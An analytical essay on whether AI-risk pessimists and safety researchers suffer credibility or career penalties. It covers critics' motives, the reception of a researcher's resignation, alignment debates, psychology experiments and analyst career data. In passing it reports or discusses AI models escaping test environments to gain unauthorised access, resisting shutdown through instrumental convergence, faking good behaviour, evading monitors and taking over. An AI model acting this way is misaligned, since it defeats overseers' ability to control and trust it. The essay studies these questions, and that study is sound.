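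| Critic | Answer to the argument | Attack on motive |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | The urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and engineers can make AI safer step by step, as they did with aircraft | Leaders of big laboratories spread fear to win rules against open models |
| Andreessen | AI has no evolved drive to survive, and nobody can test the claim that it will kill us | AI risk experts are "paid to be doomers" |
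| Sacks | Leading models have stayed close together, whereas doomers expected one to improve itself out of reach | Anthropic uses fear to obtain regulation that hurts start-ups |

Worried researchers respond to the point about evolution by citing instrumental convergence. Even an AI with no survival instinct would have a reason to avoid being switched off, they argue, because it couldn't finish its task otherwise. It is an open question whether training will produce systems that pursue goals so persistently, and LeCun can doubt that it will without treating anyone unfairly.

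Andreessen is right that nobody can test extinction by experiment, but pessimists also make smaller predictions, such as that models will get around the limits people set for them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). These incidents support this prediction, though a model that escapes from a test is far from one that could kill everyone.

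Sacks' observation, posted in August 2025, counts against forecasts that one laboratory's AI will race ahead of all the others. It counts much less against the view of Christiano, who has long expected AI to develop more gradually and still considers it dangerous.

The attacks on motive are different because they could discredit forecasts even if the forecasts were correct. Firefighters are paid to deal with fires, and people still take their warnings seriously. Someone who dismisses a researcher's warning only because she earns a living from safety work imposes a credibility penalty on her. Sacks' charge is easier to defend because it concerns a company's lobbying, and people can check which rules Anthropic supports and which competitors those rules would hurt.

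Sacks could also have done more damage than the other two because he held a government post. Despite the hostile language, Christiano, the most obvious candidate for dismissal, kept his position at CAISI throughout Sacks' time at the White House.

### The reception of Coxon's warning

By 13 September 2026, according to paddo, Coxon's resignation thread had 169 million views, though one person can account for several.

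Politicians of both parties responded. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican, had voiced his fear of the risk, and that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Cruz's remark shows that he took the danger seriously, but not that he supported Sanders' bill.

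Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disputed the end-of-the-decade timeline in Coxon's posts. Coxon had warned that laboratories were racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) replied that Coxon underrates how much model-building still depends on people to allocate resources and supply the intuition that models lack. He expects AI to become superhuman in more fields, but expects self-improvement to bring much smaller returns than insiders believe.

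Lambert's argument is about how AI research works, so its correctness doesn't depend on who makes it. He also conceded that many of these insiders had been right about AI's progress early and repeatedly, and had forecast it better than he had, but he doesn't think this makes their next forecast correct. That seems fair, though a listener with no other information should still give some weight to a good record.

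Lambert was harsher about laboratory staff as a group. He called many of them "out of touch", especially at Anthropic, and wrote that his friends elsewhere agree that people at the laboratories work with "a religious energy". A reader who accepts this has a reason to discount Coxon before hearing his argument. The only evidence is the impressions of Lambert and his friends, and such an environment could just as easily distort the judgement of staff who build AI without worrying.

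But Lambert believed that Coxon himself had acted in good faith, and he objected to people from several camps using personal details and information about Coxon's social media account to make him a scapegoat.

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. His *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) argued that Coxon was a long-standing activist who had entered the industry to change it, rather than a programmer alarmed by what he had seen at work. Goertzel cited Coxon's 2021 fellowship at a London "college of political technology" and a $20,159 scholarship, reportedly paid in 2022 by Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of the effective altruist movement. He admitted that the exact sum was "online gossip", because records naming the recipients no longer seem to be public.

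If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon is a slightly weaker witness, because he expected danger before he joined OpenAI and may have interpreted what he saw there accordingly. But his claim that people building AI fear it doesn't depend on his word, since Evan Hubinger and Joe Benton confirmed it. His background also doesn't affect whether self-improvement will be fast or slow.

Both writers suspected a planned publicity campaign. Coxon had arranged an exclusive with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, which is ordinary preparation for a public resignation. Lambert also guessed that Coxon had asked safety groups to share the posts, but thought nobody, including Coxon, had known how widely they would spread.

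Goertzel praised Coxon's technical ability and wrote that if he needed someone for pretraining, "I'd probably hire him – well if he wasn't a doomer". He was joking about a hypothetical job, but people who run AI projects rarely say publicly that they would turn down a capable engineer because of his beliefs about risk. Goertzel evidently expected his readers to find the remark reasonable.

### Yudkowsky and his fellow specialists

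Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes that current alignment work will almost certainly fail. He thinks so little of the field that we might expect its members to resent him.

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that MIRI was adopting a "death with dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to improve its chances of survival a little and count that as dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds is worth the same. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, for example, counts as much as raising it from 10 to about 18 percent. He posted this on April Fools' Day and was playful about whether he meant it, but his next long post was equally bleak and wasn't presented as a joke.

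Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) gave more than forty reasons to expect catastrophe. His central argument starts from the risk that an AI far more capable than people could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one. They would therefore have to get alignment right on the first dangerously powerful system, using methods they had tested only on weaker systems, and those methods might fail on a stronger one. He added that hardly anyone in AI safety was making progress on these problems.

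Christiano answered two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that AI might well take control from humanity for good and that many alignment projects avoid the hardest problems, then listed more than two dozen disagreements. In the first, he accepted that researchers may get only one try with the first truly dangerous system, but accused Yudkowsky of confusing this with the claim that they can learn nothing beforehand. He argued that weaker models might deceive their developers in ways that researchers can study, and might help with the research.

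Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky's conclusions were much more confident than his arguments justified. This criticizes Yudkowsky's judgement, but fairly, because Christiano gave the arguments he thought were missing. LessWrong readers made both posts among the most upvoted in the forum's history, so they evidently rewarded both Yudkowsky's warning and Christiano's rebuttal.

Funders also judged MIRI partly on its technical work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor in the field, asked outside experts to review MIRI's papers. Most were unimpressed, and Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 while stating strong reservations about the research. It granted $3.75 million over three years in 2017, after a respected machine-learning researcher praised MIRI's new work on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI was pessimistic in both years, so pessimism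 can't explain the difference.

By January 2024 MIRI no longer expected alignment research, including its own, to succeed in time, and it put policy and public communication first. It could afford this because donors had given it large sums in cryptocurrency in 2021. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and asked for $6 million. Because MIRI had hardly needed to ask for money in between, it is hard to tell whether the 2022 posts drove any donors away.

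Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, then wrote a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "it" is superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. Specialists who reviewed the book mostly returned to Christiano's objection. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, argued that the case depends on AI becoming unstoppable very suddenly, and that the book barely defends this assumption. The philosopher Will MacAskill also objected to the assumption, and pointed out that an AI with imperfect goals would not necessarily want to take over. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety non-profit Redwood Research, enjoyed most of the book and was also concerned about an AI takeover, but did not accept that disaster was nearly certain.

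All three reviewers take AI risk seriously but disputed the reasoning. Writers outside the field were quicker to belittle the authors. The Atlantic headlined science writer Adam Becker's 2025 review *The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying*, though editors usually choose headlines, so the insult may not have been his. People laughed at a White House briefing in March 2023 when a reporter quoted Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die.

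Reviews can't show how often specialists ignore Yudkowsky, because researchers who think he isn't worth reading don't write them. In Field's survey, most AI researchers had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, though much of Yudkowsky's case depends on it. Some may have dismissed the idea because he is its best-known advocate, but most have probably just been busy with other things.

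### Pressure on optimists

Among people who expect catastrophe, optimists, rather than pessimists, may risk their reputations. At the February 2026 summit on existential risk, the median p(doom) was 25 percent, so someone at 1 percent would have been further from the median than someone at 45 percent. Lambert thinks something similar happens to staff at the laboratories, where living among people with extreme expectations makes those expectations seem normal.

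Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope tested the safety community's tolerance for disagreement more than most by putting the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent in *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argued that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child, because developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain.

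In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope attacked one of the pessimists' arguments. It holds that a trained model is probably faking good behaviour, because many more possible goals would lead it to fake than to behave well sincerely. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work. Far more mathematical functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. Hubinger answered that they had counted the wrong things, and that a proper version of the argument gives more weight to simpler possibilities.

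This was an argument about reasoning, much like the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was less welcoming when Pope published a long critique of one of his interviews in 2023. He remarked on its length and asked Pope to pick out his strongest point. Busy people often do this, but Yudkowsky expects readers to work through more than forty reasons for despair, and he could have been more patient with a reply.

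In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the pessimists' main funder, held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk. Pope won one of two first prizes, worth $50,000, for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to escape its training suddenly. Other winners argued that AI was unlikely to deceive its developers or that investors in financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. The contest shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay people to disagree with it, but it is limited evidence about who gets regular support, because a prize costs a funder much less than years of grants.

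Alex Turner also doesn't fit easily into either of two camps. In 2024, while at Google DeepMind, he argued that many of the standard arguments for extinction from AI were wrong, but two years later he resigned over the company's military contract.

The founders of Mechanize met a more hostile reception. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI trends and has received money from donors concerned about safety. In April 2025 they launched Mechanize to automate all work. People in the safety community accused them of using knowledge and reputations built with that money to speed up the technology the donors feared.

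This looks more like a loyalty penalty than a credibility penalty. Barnett had argued publicly against MIRI's views in 2023, while he was at Epoch, and that caused far less anger. His critics objected to what he and his co-founders were now doing. Optimists who lose the safety community's approval can often turn to people with much more money. The founders' investors included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

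### Whether safety researchers profit from alarm

Andreessen's phrase "paid to be doomers" is partly true, since a safety non-profit that announced the danger had passed would soon lose its donors. Much of the field also has financial ties to the same people. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was an early investor in Anthropic. A critic can therefore argue that Moskovitz paid people to warn about AI while he owned part of a company that markets itself as the careful alternative.

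Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. This removes most of his personal interest. But the charity can now give away more if Anthropic does well, so the people it funds may still hesitate to attack the company.

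The main reply to the charge that pessimists profit from alarm is that talented engineers can earn more doing other work. OpenAI staff reportedly earned about $800,000 a year in 2024, including equity, so someone who instead worked for a safety non-profit at $200,000 would give up $600,000 a year. Coxon gave up shares, and MIRI stopped prioritising the research that had attracted its largest grants. MIRI now raises money to spread its warning, but an organisation that cared mainly about income would be unlikely to start by telling donors that its main work would probably fail.

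This reply is convincing about individuals who could have worked elsewhere, but it doesn't address a subtler version of the charge, that money can distort the field even if everyone is sincere. Suppose 100 people apply to a funder, and half of them think a catastrophe is likely. If the funder supports half of the worried applicants and a tenth of the others, it will fund 25 worried researchers and 5 unworried ones. Five-sixths of the field will be worried, although nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind. Outsiders who treat the field's average estimate as independent expert opinion would be misled.

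Optimists' opinions are subject to a similar selection effect. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, LeCun and Goertzel build it, and investors rarely back founders who think their product will kill people. The money at stake is also far more than the $6 million MIRI asked for. Financial interest is therefore at least as good a reason to discount reassurances about AI as to discount warnings.

The suspicion that laboratories use alarm as marketing is easier to test. When Coxon resigned, the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk of extinction would have to appear in the prospectus for its stock market listing, SiliconANGLE reported. Investors can sue a company for misleading them in a prospectus, so what it writes there carries more legal risk than a post on X. But companies also list remote dangers in prospectuses to protect themselves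 from lawsuits, so a paragraph on extinction would reveal little about what Anthropic's executives believe. Leaving it out would reveal more, because the omission would be much harder to explain.

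## Experiments on bearers of bad news and on dissenters

Nobody can observe how Jacob Coxon's career would have gone if he had kept quiet. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to hear from a pessimist or an optimist. If the groups are large enough and react differently, the speaker's pessimism is the likely cause. But most of the experiments relevant to alignment researchers don't involve AI, and several measure only how much people like someone.

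### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined the term "MUM effect" for people's tendency to keep mum about undesirable messages. Participants in their experiment learned that another student, who had not arrived yet, should phone home about good or bad news. When the student arrived, participants were less likely to reveal which kind of news it was if it was bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser wanted to rule out other explanations, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious punishment for delivering the message.

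People hesitate to pass on bad news even to strangers they will never meet, whose anger they have little reason to fear. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, finders returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news in every city except Madrid. When it was trivial, the kind of news made no difference.

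*It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news to deliver face to face, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to deliver bad news than good, whichever channel they used. The results fit a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern for their own image.

This makes it harder to detect self-censorship by comparing researchers' public and private estimates. A researcher who privately says 40 percent but tells a school audience 10 percent may be sparing the audience rather than protecting herself, so the gap alone would not show that she fears a penalty.

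### Disliking the messenger

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reported eleven experiments on how people treat someone who delivers bad news but did not cause it. In the first, participants won $2 if a research assistant drew the right kind of number, odd or even, from a hat. A second assistant only read out the result. Participants who lost rated her as less likeable than winners did.

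The other experiments tested what makes people dislike the messenger more, and *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of them. Participants who imagined getting bad biopsy results disliked the nurse who told them but not a second nurse who was there to book the next appointment. Participants were also harsher on an airline employee announcing a three-hour delay if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot than if flights were still leaving in order. John and colleagues suggest that people are trying to make sense of bad luck, which is harder when the news is unexpected or seems unfair.

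People also suspected the messenger's motives. In one experiment, they could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's main headline in The Wall Street Journal would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the assistant who told them the result had been hoping they would fail. Participants disliked a messenger less when John and colleagues let them know that the messenger meant well.

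If this applies to AI, a researcher who gives a p(doom) of 25 percent should be disliked more at a machine-learning conference, where the figure would surprise people, than at a summit on existential risk. Listeners should also dislike a pessimist less if they believe she wants to prevent the disaster, and more if they have heard she is "paid to be a doomer".

The messengers in these experiments reported facts that nobody doubted, whereas a researcher who gives a p(doom) is offering her own judgement, which many listeners will think is wrong. John and colleagues found that dislike of a messenger is distinct from the reaction to information one disagrees with, so an AI pessimist might face both. People can also dislike her without disbelieving her. The closest evidence on disbelief is one experiment in which, Warren notes, people also judged bearers of bad news less competent.

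### Holding out against a group

In 1951 Stanley Schachter published an experiment on how groups treat a member who keeps disagreeing with them. He had student clubs discuss the case of a juvenile delinquent, Johnny Rocco, and decide how leniently to treat him. Three people in each club were working for Schachter. One agreed with the majority throughout, one began with an extreme view and gradually gave it up, and one held an extreme view to the end.

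Members then said whom they would keep if the club had to shrink, and nominated people for committees. They were most willing to drop the person who had kept disagreeing, and tended to nominate him for the dullest committee. The one who had changed his mind fared about as well as the one who had always agreed, so members penalized people for continuing to disagree rather than for having disagreed at first.

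Wesselmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with mixed results, according to FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication*, part of a catalogue of replications in psychology. Members again voted against the person who held out, though the effect was smaller. The pattern of who talked to whom tended in the same direction as in 1951. The committee result did not replicate, so the evidence is now weakest for assignment to a dull committee, the experiment's closest equivalent to losing a project at work.

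Schachter's holdout had no special knowledge of Johnny Rocco, and the club lost nothing by ignoring him. A laboratory that excludes a safety researcher could lose skills it needs, which suggests that it would be more tolerant than Schachter's clubs. But a safety researcher's dissent might also reduce the value of colleagues' shares, a risk club members did not face, which suggests that a laboratory would be less tolerant.

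### Refusing what others agreed to do

A person who refuses to take part in something implies that those who took part did wrong. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) tested how people react to this. In their first study, some participants gave a speech against their own opinions at the experimenter's request, then rated another person who had either complied or refused on principle. Uninvolved observers rated the same people.

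Two further studies used a detective task. Participants had to pick one of three burglary suspects, whose descriptions pointed to the only black man. They then saw a form supposedly from an earlier participant, who had either picked the black man or refused to choose because the task was offensive. The table gives the results from Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*. The effects are differences between average ratings, in standard deviations.

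| Study | People analysed | Those who had complied | Uninvolved observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 60 | Preferred the obedient person (1.19) | Preferred the rebel (0.72) |
| Detective task | 49 | Leaned towards the obedient person (0.71, not significant) | Leaned towards the rebel (0.53, not significant) |
| Detective task, men only | 117 | Preferred the obedient person (0.61) | No clear preference |

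In the third study, participants who expected the rebel to reject them tended to dislike him more. In a fourth, some participants first wrote about a quality or value that mattered to them and made them feel good about themselves. These participants did not reject the rebel, which suggests that people resent him less when they feel secure about their own character.

These findings are shaky. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) describes a 2015 replication of the fourth study. The replication recruited participants online and analyzed data from 75 of them. Participants who did not do the writing exercise again rated the rebel lower than the obedient person, by about half a standard deviation, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 20 and 28 people in the two groups, the replication had a roughly even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the third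 study. Monin also objected that the replicators had replaced an eight-minute essay with a short online question.

FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels* reports that a second replication, from a collection of student projects, also failed. Replication Index adds that the original results cluster suspiciously close to the significance threshold. The effect may well exist, but it is probably smaller than Monin and colleagues reported.

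Even so, their experiment resembles a resignation on principle more closely than the others do. Suppose two researchers at a laboratory both think its plans are reckless. One resigns and says that nobody should be doing this work. The other has the same information but stays, so the resignation reads as a judgement on him. He can accept that judgement or decide that his former colleague is self-righteous. A stranger who reads about the resignation in a newspaper has not faced the same choice, so he can admire it without feeling judged.

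We therefore expect colleagues who share a resigning researcher's fears to resent the resignation most, since those who think AI is safe have no reason to feel guilty about staying. A general forecast should cause less resentment, because a researcher can put the risk at 30 percent without implying that colleagues ought to quit.

Coxon's reception doesn't fit this well, because Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Colleagues who resented him may have kept quiet. Hubinger and Marks also work on safety, and believing that their jobs reduce the danger might protect them much as the writing exercise protected Monin's participants. If so, staff who make models more capable should resent a resignation more than safety staff do.

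Research on workplaces is also divided. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) point to studies suggesting that a principled objection can reaffirm values a group already holds, so observers respond well to it. Frontier laboratories say they value safety, so an objector there can appeal to that value.

### Scientists who take a public position

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how advocacy affects a scientist's credibility. As one of the researchers explained in The Conversation, in the summer of 2014 they asked over 1,200 American adults to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The post had six versions, which differed in how far they went in advocating a policy.

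Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson's posts did not measurably reduce his credibility when they discussed policy options, urged people to act, or even recommended one specific measure. Readers trusted him less only when he called for new nuclear power plants.

If the 1,235 people were split equally among the six posts, each post had about 200 readers. A comparison between two groups of that size would usually detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations but would often miss one of 0.1, so the experiment could have missed small losses of credibility. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to treat the result as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

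If the public treats AI researchers as it treated Wilson, it will probably penalize them little for a general warning but more for demanding a divisive policy, such as a ban on more capable models. But Wilson never gave a probability of human extinction, and by 2014 climate change was a familiar danger. He was also dealing with the public rather than colleagues or an employer.

According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Americans also see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they think AI science is causing unintended consequences. Their opinion of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025. A researcher who warns about AI may face the same distrust, or she may benefit from sounding more careful than her peers.

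### Tests of AI warnings

No published experiment appears to have varied only who delivers a warning about AI catastrophe, or only how high a probability the warning gives. Field's survey came closest. He randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; a warning about technology by Bill Joy; Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future; or a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

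Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only large differences. Russell's passage also differed from Aschenbrenner's in argument and style, so even if readers preferred it, we could not say whether they trusted him or his reasoning. To separate the two, Field would have had to attribute the same text to Russell for some readers and to Aschenbrenner for others.

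Experiments on messages about AI can be much larger than this. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how positive and negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment influenced 2,142 Americans. The positive accounts made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. An experiment of that size on warnings of extinction could change only the speaker's name or the stated probability.

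Nate Soares, who expects catastrophe unless AI development stops, spoke at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which he co-wrote, compares 89 attendees' estimates of the risk before and after the event. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20 percent lowered it. His extreme position evidently didn't stop him from persuading newcomers. But the study had no comparison group that heard a milder speaker, and people who already had high estimates had less room to raise them.

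Political consultants have tested famous messengers less formally. In July 2026 the firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to rate a script as they listened. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach, and catastrophic risk seemed much more plausible to both groups.

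Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so the result is suggestive at best. It fits the idea that a pessimist does better by describing an incident than by asking people to trust her. It also suggests that a messenger's credibility depends on the audience's politics.

Warnings of extinction may also get little response, whoever gives them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. The researchers work for campaigning and communications organisations and were arguing for a shift from catastrophic to concrete messages. Their result is about what moves people to act, and someone can believe a forecast of extinction without campaigning about it.

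### An experiment with identical proposals

In a better experiment, reviewers would receive the same research proposal with notes about its author that differed only in her stated views. The proposal could be for a method of detecting when a model is evading its monitors, which is useful whether the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent or 50 percent. Every note would describe the author's training and past work in the same words and leave out her name, because reviewers in such a small field would notice an invented one.

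| Two versions of the note | What a lower score for the second would suggest |
|---|---|
| No forecast; a 50 percent chance of catastrophe | A penalty for pessimism |
| No forecast; a 2 percent chance | A penalty for optimism |
| A 50 percent chance; the same, plus a statement that her own laboratory has no adequate plan | An extra penalty for criticising an employer |

Without the version that has no forecast, the organisers could not tell whether a difference between the 2 percent and 50 percent versions was a penalty for pessimists or a bonus for optimists.

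Reviewers would score the method's technical soundness and say whether they would fund it, ask the author for advice, hire her, and give her access to an unreleased model. They would be asked separately whether they like her, since a reviewer might find the pessimist tiresome and still fund her. If a reviewer found her brilliant but did not trust her with secrets, that would be closer to a loyalty penalty than to a credibility penalty.

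Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations 80 percent of the time takes about 175 reviewers per version, or 700 for the four versions. At Field's response rate of 10 percent, the organisers would have to invite 7,000 people. That is practical for machine-learning researchers, since AI Impacts found more than 18,000 working addresses, but impossible for safety specialists, since there are only about 600. The organisers could ask each specialist to score several proposals, but specialists who saw one author forecast 2 percent and another forecast 50 percent might guess the experiment's purpose.

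A lower score for the pessimist would not settle whether the penalty was unfair, because a reviewer might say that a 50 percent forecast is fair evidence of poor judgement. A second task could address this objection by giving reviewers a report of a real flaw in a safety test, along with the code needed to confirm it in ten minutes. Only the reporter's stated p(doom) would vary. If reviewers more often dismissed the pessimist's report without running the code, they would be ignoring a true warning that they could easily have checked.

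Managers at frontier laboratories, who decide on projects and promotions, would be the hardest people to recruit. A laboratory could run the test itself by adding invented proposals to an internal funding round, provided that it told managers beforehand that some proposals might be tests and afterwards which ones were. The test would measure only how managers treat a stranger's proposal. A manager who scores a stranger fairly might still sideline a colleague whose recent interview led to a week of calls from reporters.

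## Career records and engineering disasters in other fields

Experiments with invented proposals can show how managers rate strangers, but not how pessimism affects a real career over ten years. Data on stock analysts come closer to showing this. Analysts publish earnings forecasts under their own names, companies report actual earnings within months, and a commercial database records each analyst's employer. Economists can therefore test whether more pessimistic analysts had worse careers than equally accurate colleagues.

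### Analysts who stand apart

Scharfstein and Stein's herding model predicts that people who have yet to establish a reputation will stay close to the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon tested this on analysts' careers in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000). Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after forecasts far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. Consistent with these risks, inexperienced analysts deviated less from the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often.

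A bold forecast can be above or below the consensus, so this penalty is for departing from the consensus rather than for pessimism. Disappearing from the database is also a rough measure of that penalty, because analysts who disappear may have moved to better jobs elsewhere.

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, dealt with both problems. They followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000 and tracked moves between the ten most prestigious houses and the rest, rather than counting departures. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, 2.7 percent of those at lesser houses moved up in a typical year, and 7.8 percent of those at the top houses moved down.

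To measure accuracy, they ranked the analysts covering each company by the size of their errors, then averaged each analyst's ranks over three years. To measure optimism, they counted how often an analyst's forecast was above the average of the other analysts' forecasts. They then estimated how each score affected an analyst's chance of moving up or down, controlling for experience, employer, year and the kind of companies covered. The estimates for optimism and pessimism also control for accuracy.

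| Analysts, compared with all others | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | 52% lower | 62% higher |
| Most accurate tenth | 41% higher | 32% lower (not significant) |
| Most optimistic tenth | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Most pessimistic tenth | 6% lower (not significant) | 10% higher (not significant) |

Accuracy and optimism both helped analysts' careers, and optimism seems to have helped more with promotion. The most pessimistic analysts did slightly worse than the others, but the differences could easily be chance. So the brokerage houses apparently rewarded optimists without doing much to punish pessimists. Pessimists still lost promotions to optimistic colleagues who were no better at forecasting, but someone who looked only at the pessimists would have seen nothing wrong.

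### When the employer has something to sell

Brokerage houses had reasons to favor optimistic analysts. Optimistic forecasts attract buyers, who pay commission. A house may also act as a company's underwriter, selling the company's new shares to the public, and a pessimistic forecast from the house's own analyst hurts that business.

Hong and Kubik found that this conflict of interest mattered. Being in the most optimistic tenth lowered an analyst's yearly chance of moving down by 1.7 percentage points if she covered none of her employer's underwriting clients, and by about three points more if such clients made up 5 percent of the companies she covered. Inaccuracy also did less harm to analysts who covered such clients. Both differences are significant only at the 10 percent level, so the evidence for them is only suggestive. During the stock market boom of the late 1990s, the penalty for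 inaccuracy fell for analysts generally.

They give the example of Merrill Lynch, where the internet analyst Jonathan Cohen used valuation models and couldn't accept the numbers that companies' managers gave him. After he left, Merrill hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to accept them. In 2003 Blodget agreed to a lifetime ban from the securities industry, without admitting wrongdoing, after regulators accused him of publicly recommending shares that he disparaged in private emails. Few cases of what Kuran called knowledge falsification are so well documented, and this one is only because regulators had the power to demand the emails.

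Another explanation for biased forecasts, proposed by Ke and Yu (2006), is that analysts slant them to please a company's managers, who then give the analysts better access to private information. Ke and Yu's results held whether or not the analyst's firm did investment banking, which is hard to explain if underwriting fees are the only cause of the bias.

Both motives have counterparts in AI. A safety researcher at a frontier laboratory assesses her own employer's product, so the conflict affects more than a few per cent of her work. It should be strongest when she judges whether a particular model is safe to release or whether the company has a workable plan, especially if the company is about to sell shares. Outside evaluators such as METR don't share in a laboratory's sales, but they need access to its models, which gives them the motive that Ke and Yu describe.

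Reputation protected some analysts. Each year *Institutional Investor* magazine names the analysts whom fund managers rate most highly. Being in the least accurate tenth raised these analysts' chance of moving down by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for other analysts. Evan Hubinger's standing may protect him in the same way.

### Why one study finds 82 percent and others far less

Employees who accuse their own company of wrongdoing seem to fare much worse than analysts, whose employers expect some of their forecasts to be wrong. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 cases of reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82 percent lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties.

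That is 14 of 17 cases, and not all 14 look like retaliation. One was a HealthSouth executive who had taken part in the fraud and received a 27-month prison sentence. Another was ICG's new chief executive, who forced the company to reveal its problems, left within a month and was running a different company within a year. Others sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired them for speaking or they had spoken in revenge for being fired. Still, several of the stories are grim. One man moved house five times in ten years. Another could not find work, and someone broke into his home.

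Surveys of ordinary employees produce lower figures. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American organisation that promotes corporate ethics programmes, surveyed 2,845 employees of for-profit companies in 2023. According to its report, *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), 46 percent had observed misconduct, 64 percent of those had reported it, and 49 percent of those who reported it believed they had suffered retaliation. The most common kind was exclusion, such as being ignored by colleagues or a supervisor. Dyck and colleagues would not have counted exclusion, so the survey figure would probably be lower still under their stricter definition.

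ECI's retaliation figures vary widely. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the rate at 44 percent, double the 22 percent of 2013. In Corporate Compliance Insights' *Patricia Harned Discusses the Rise of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, ECI's chief executive gave a later figure of nearly eight in ten. The 2024 publication, which covers only for-profit companies, gives 66 percent for 2020. Workplaces can change, but differences this large within a decade probably also depend on whom ECI asked and how.

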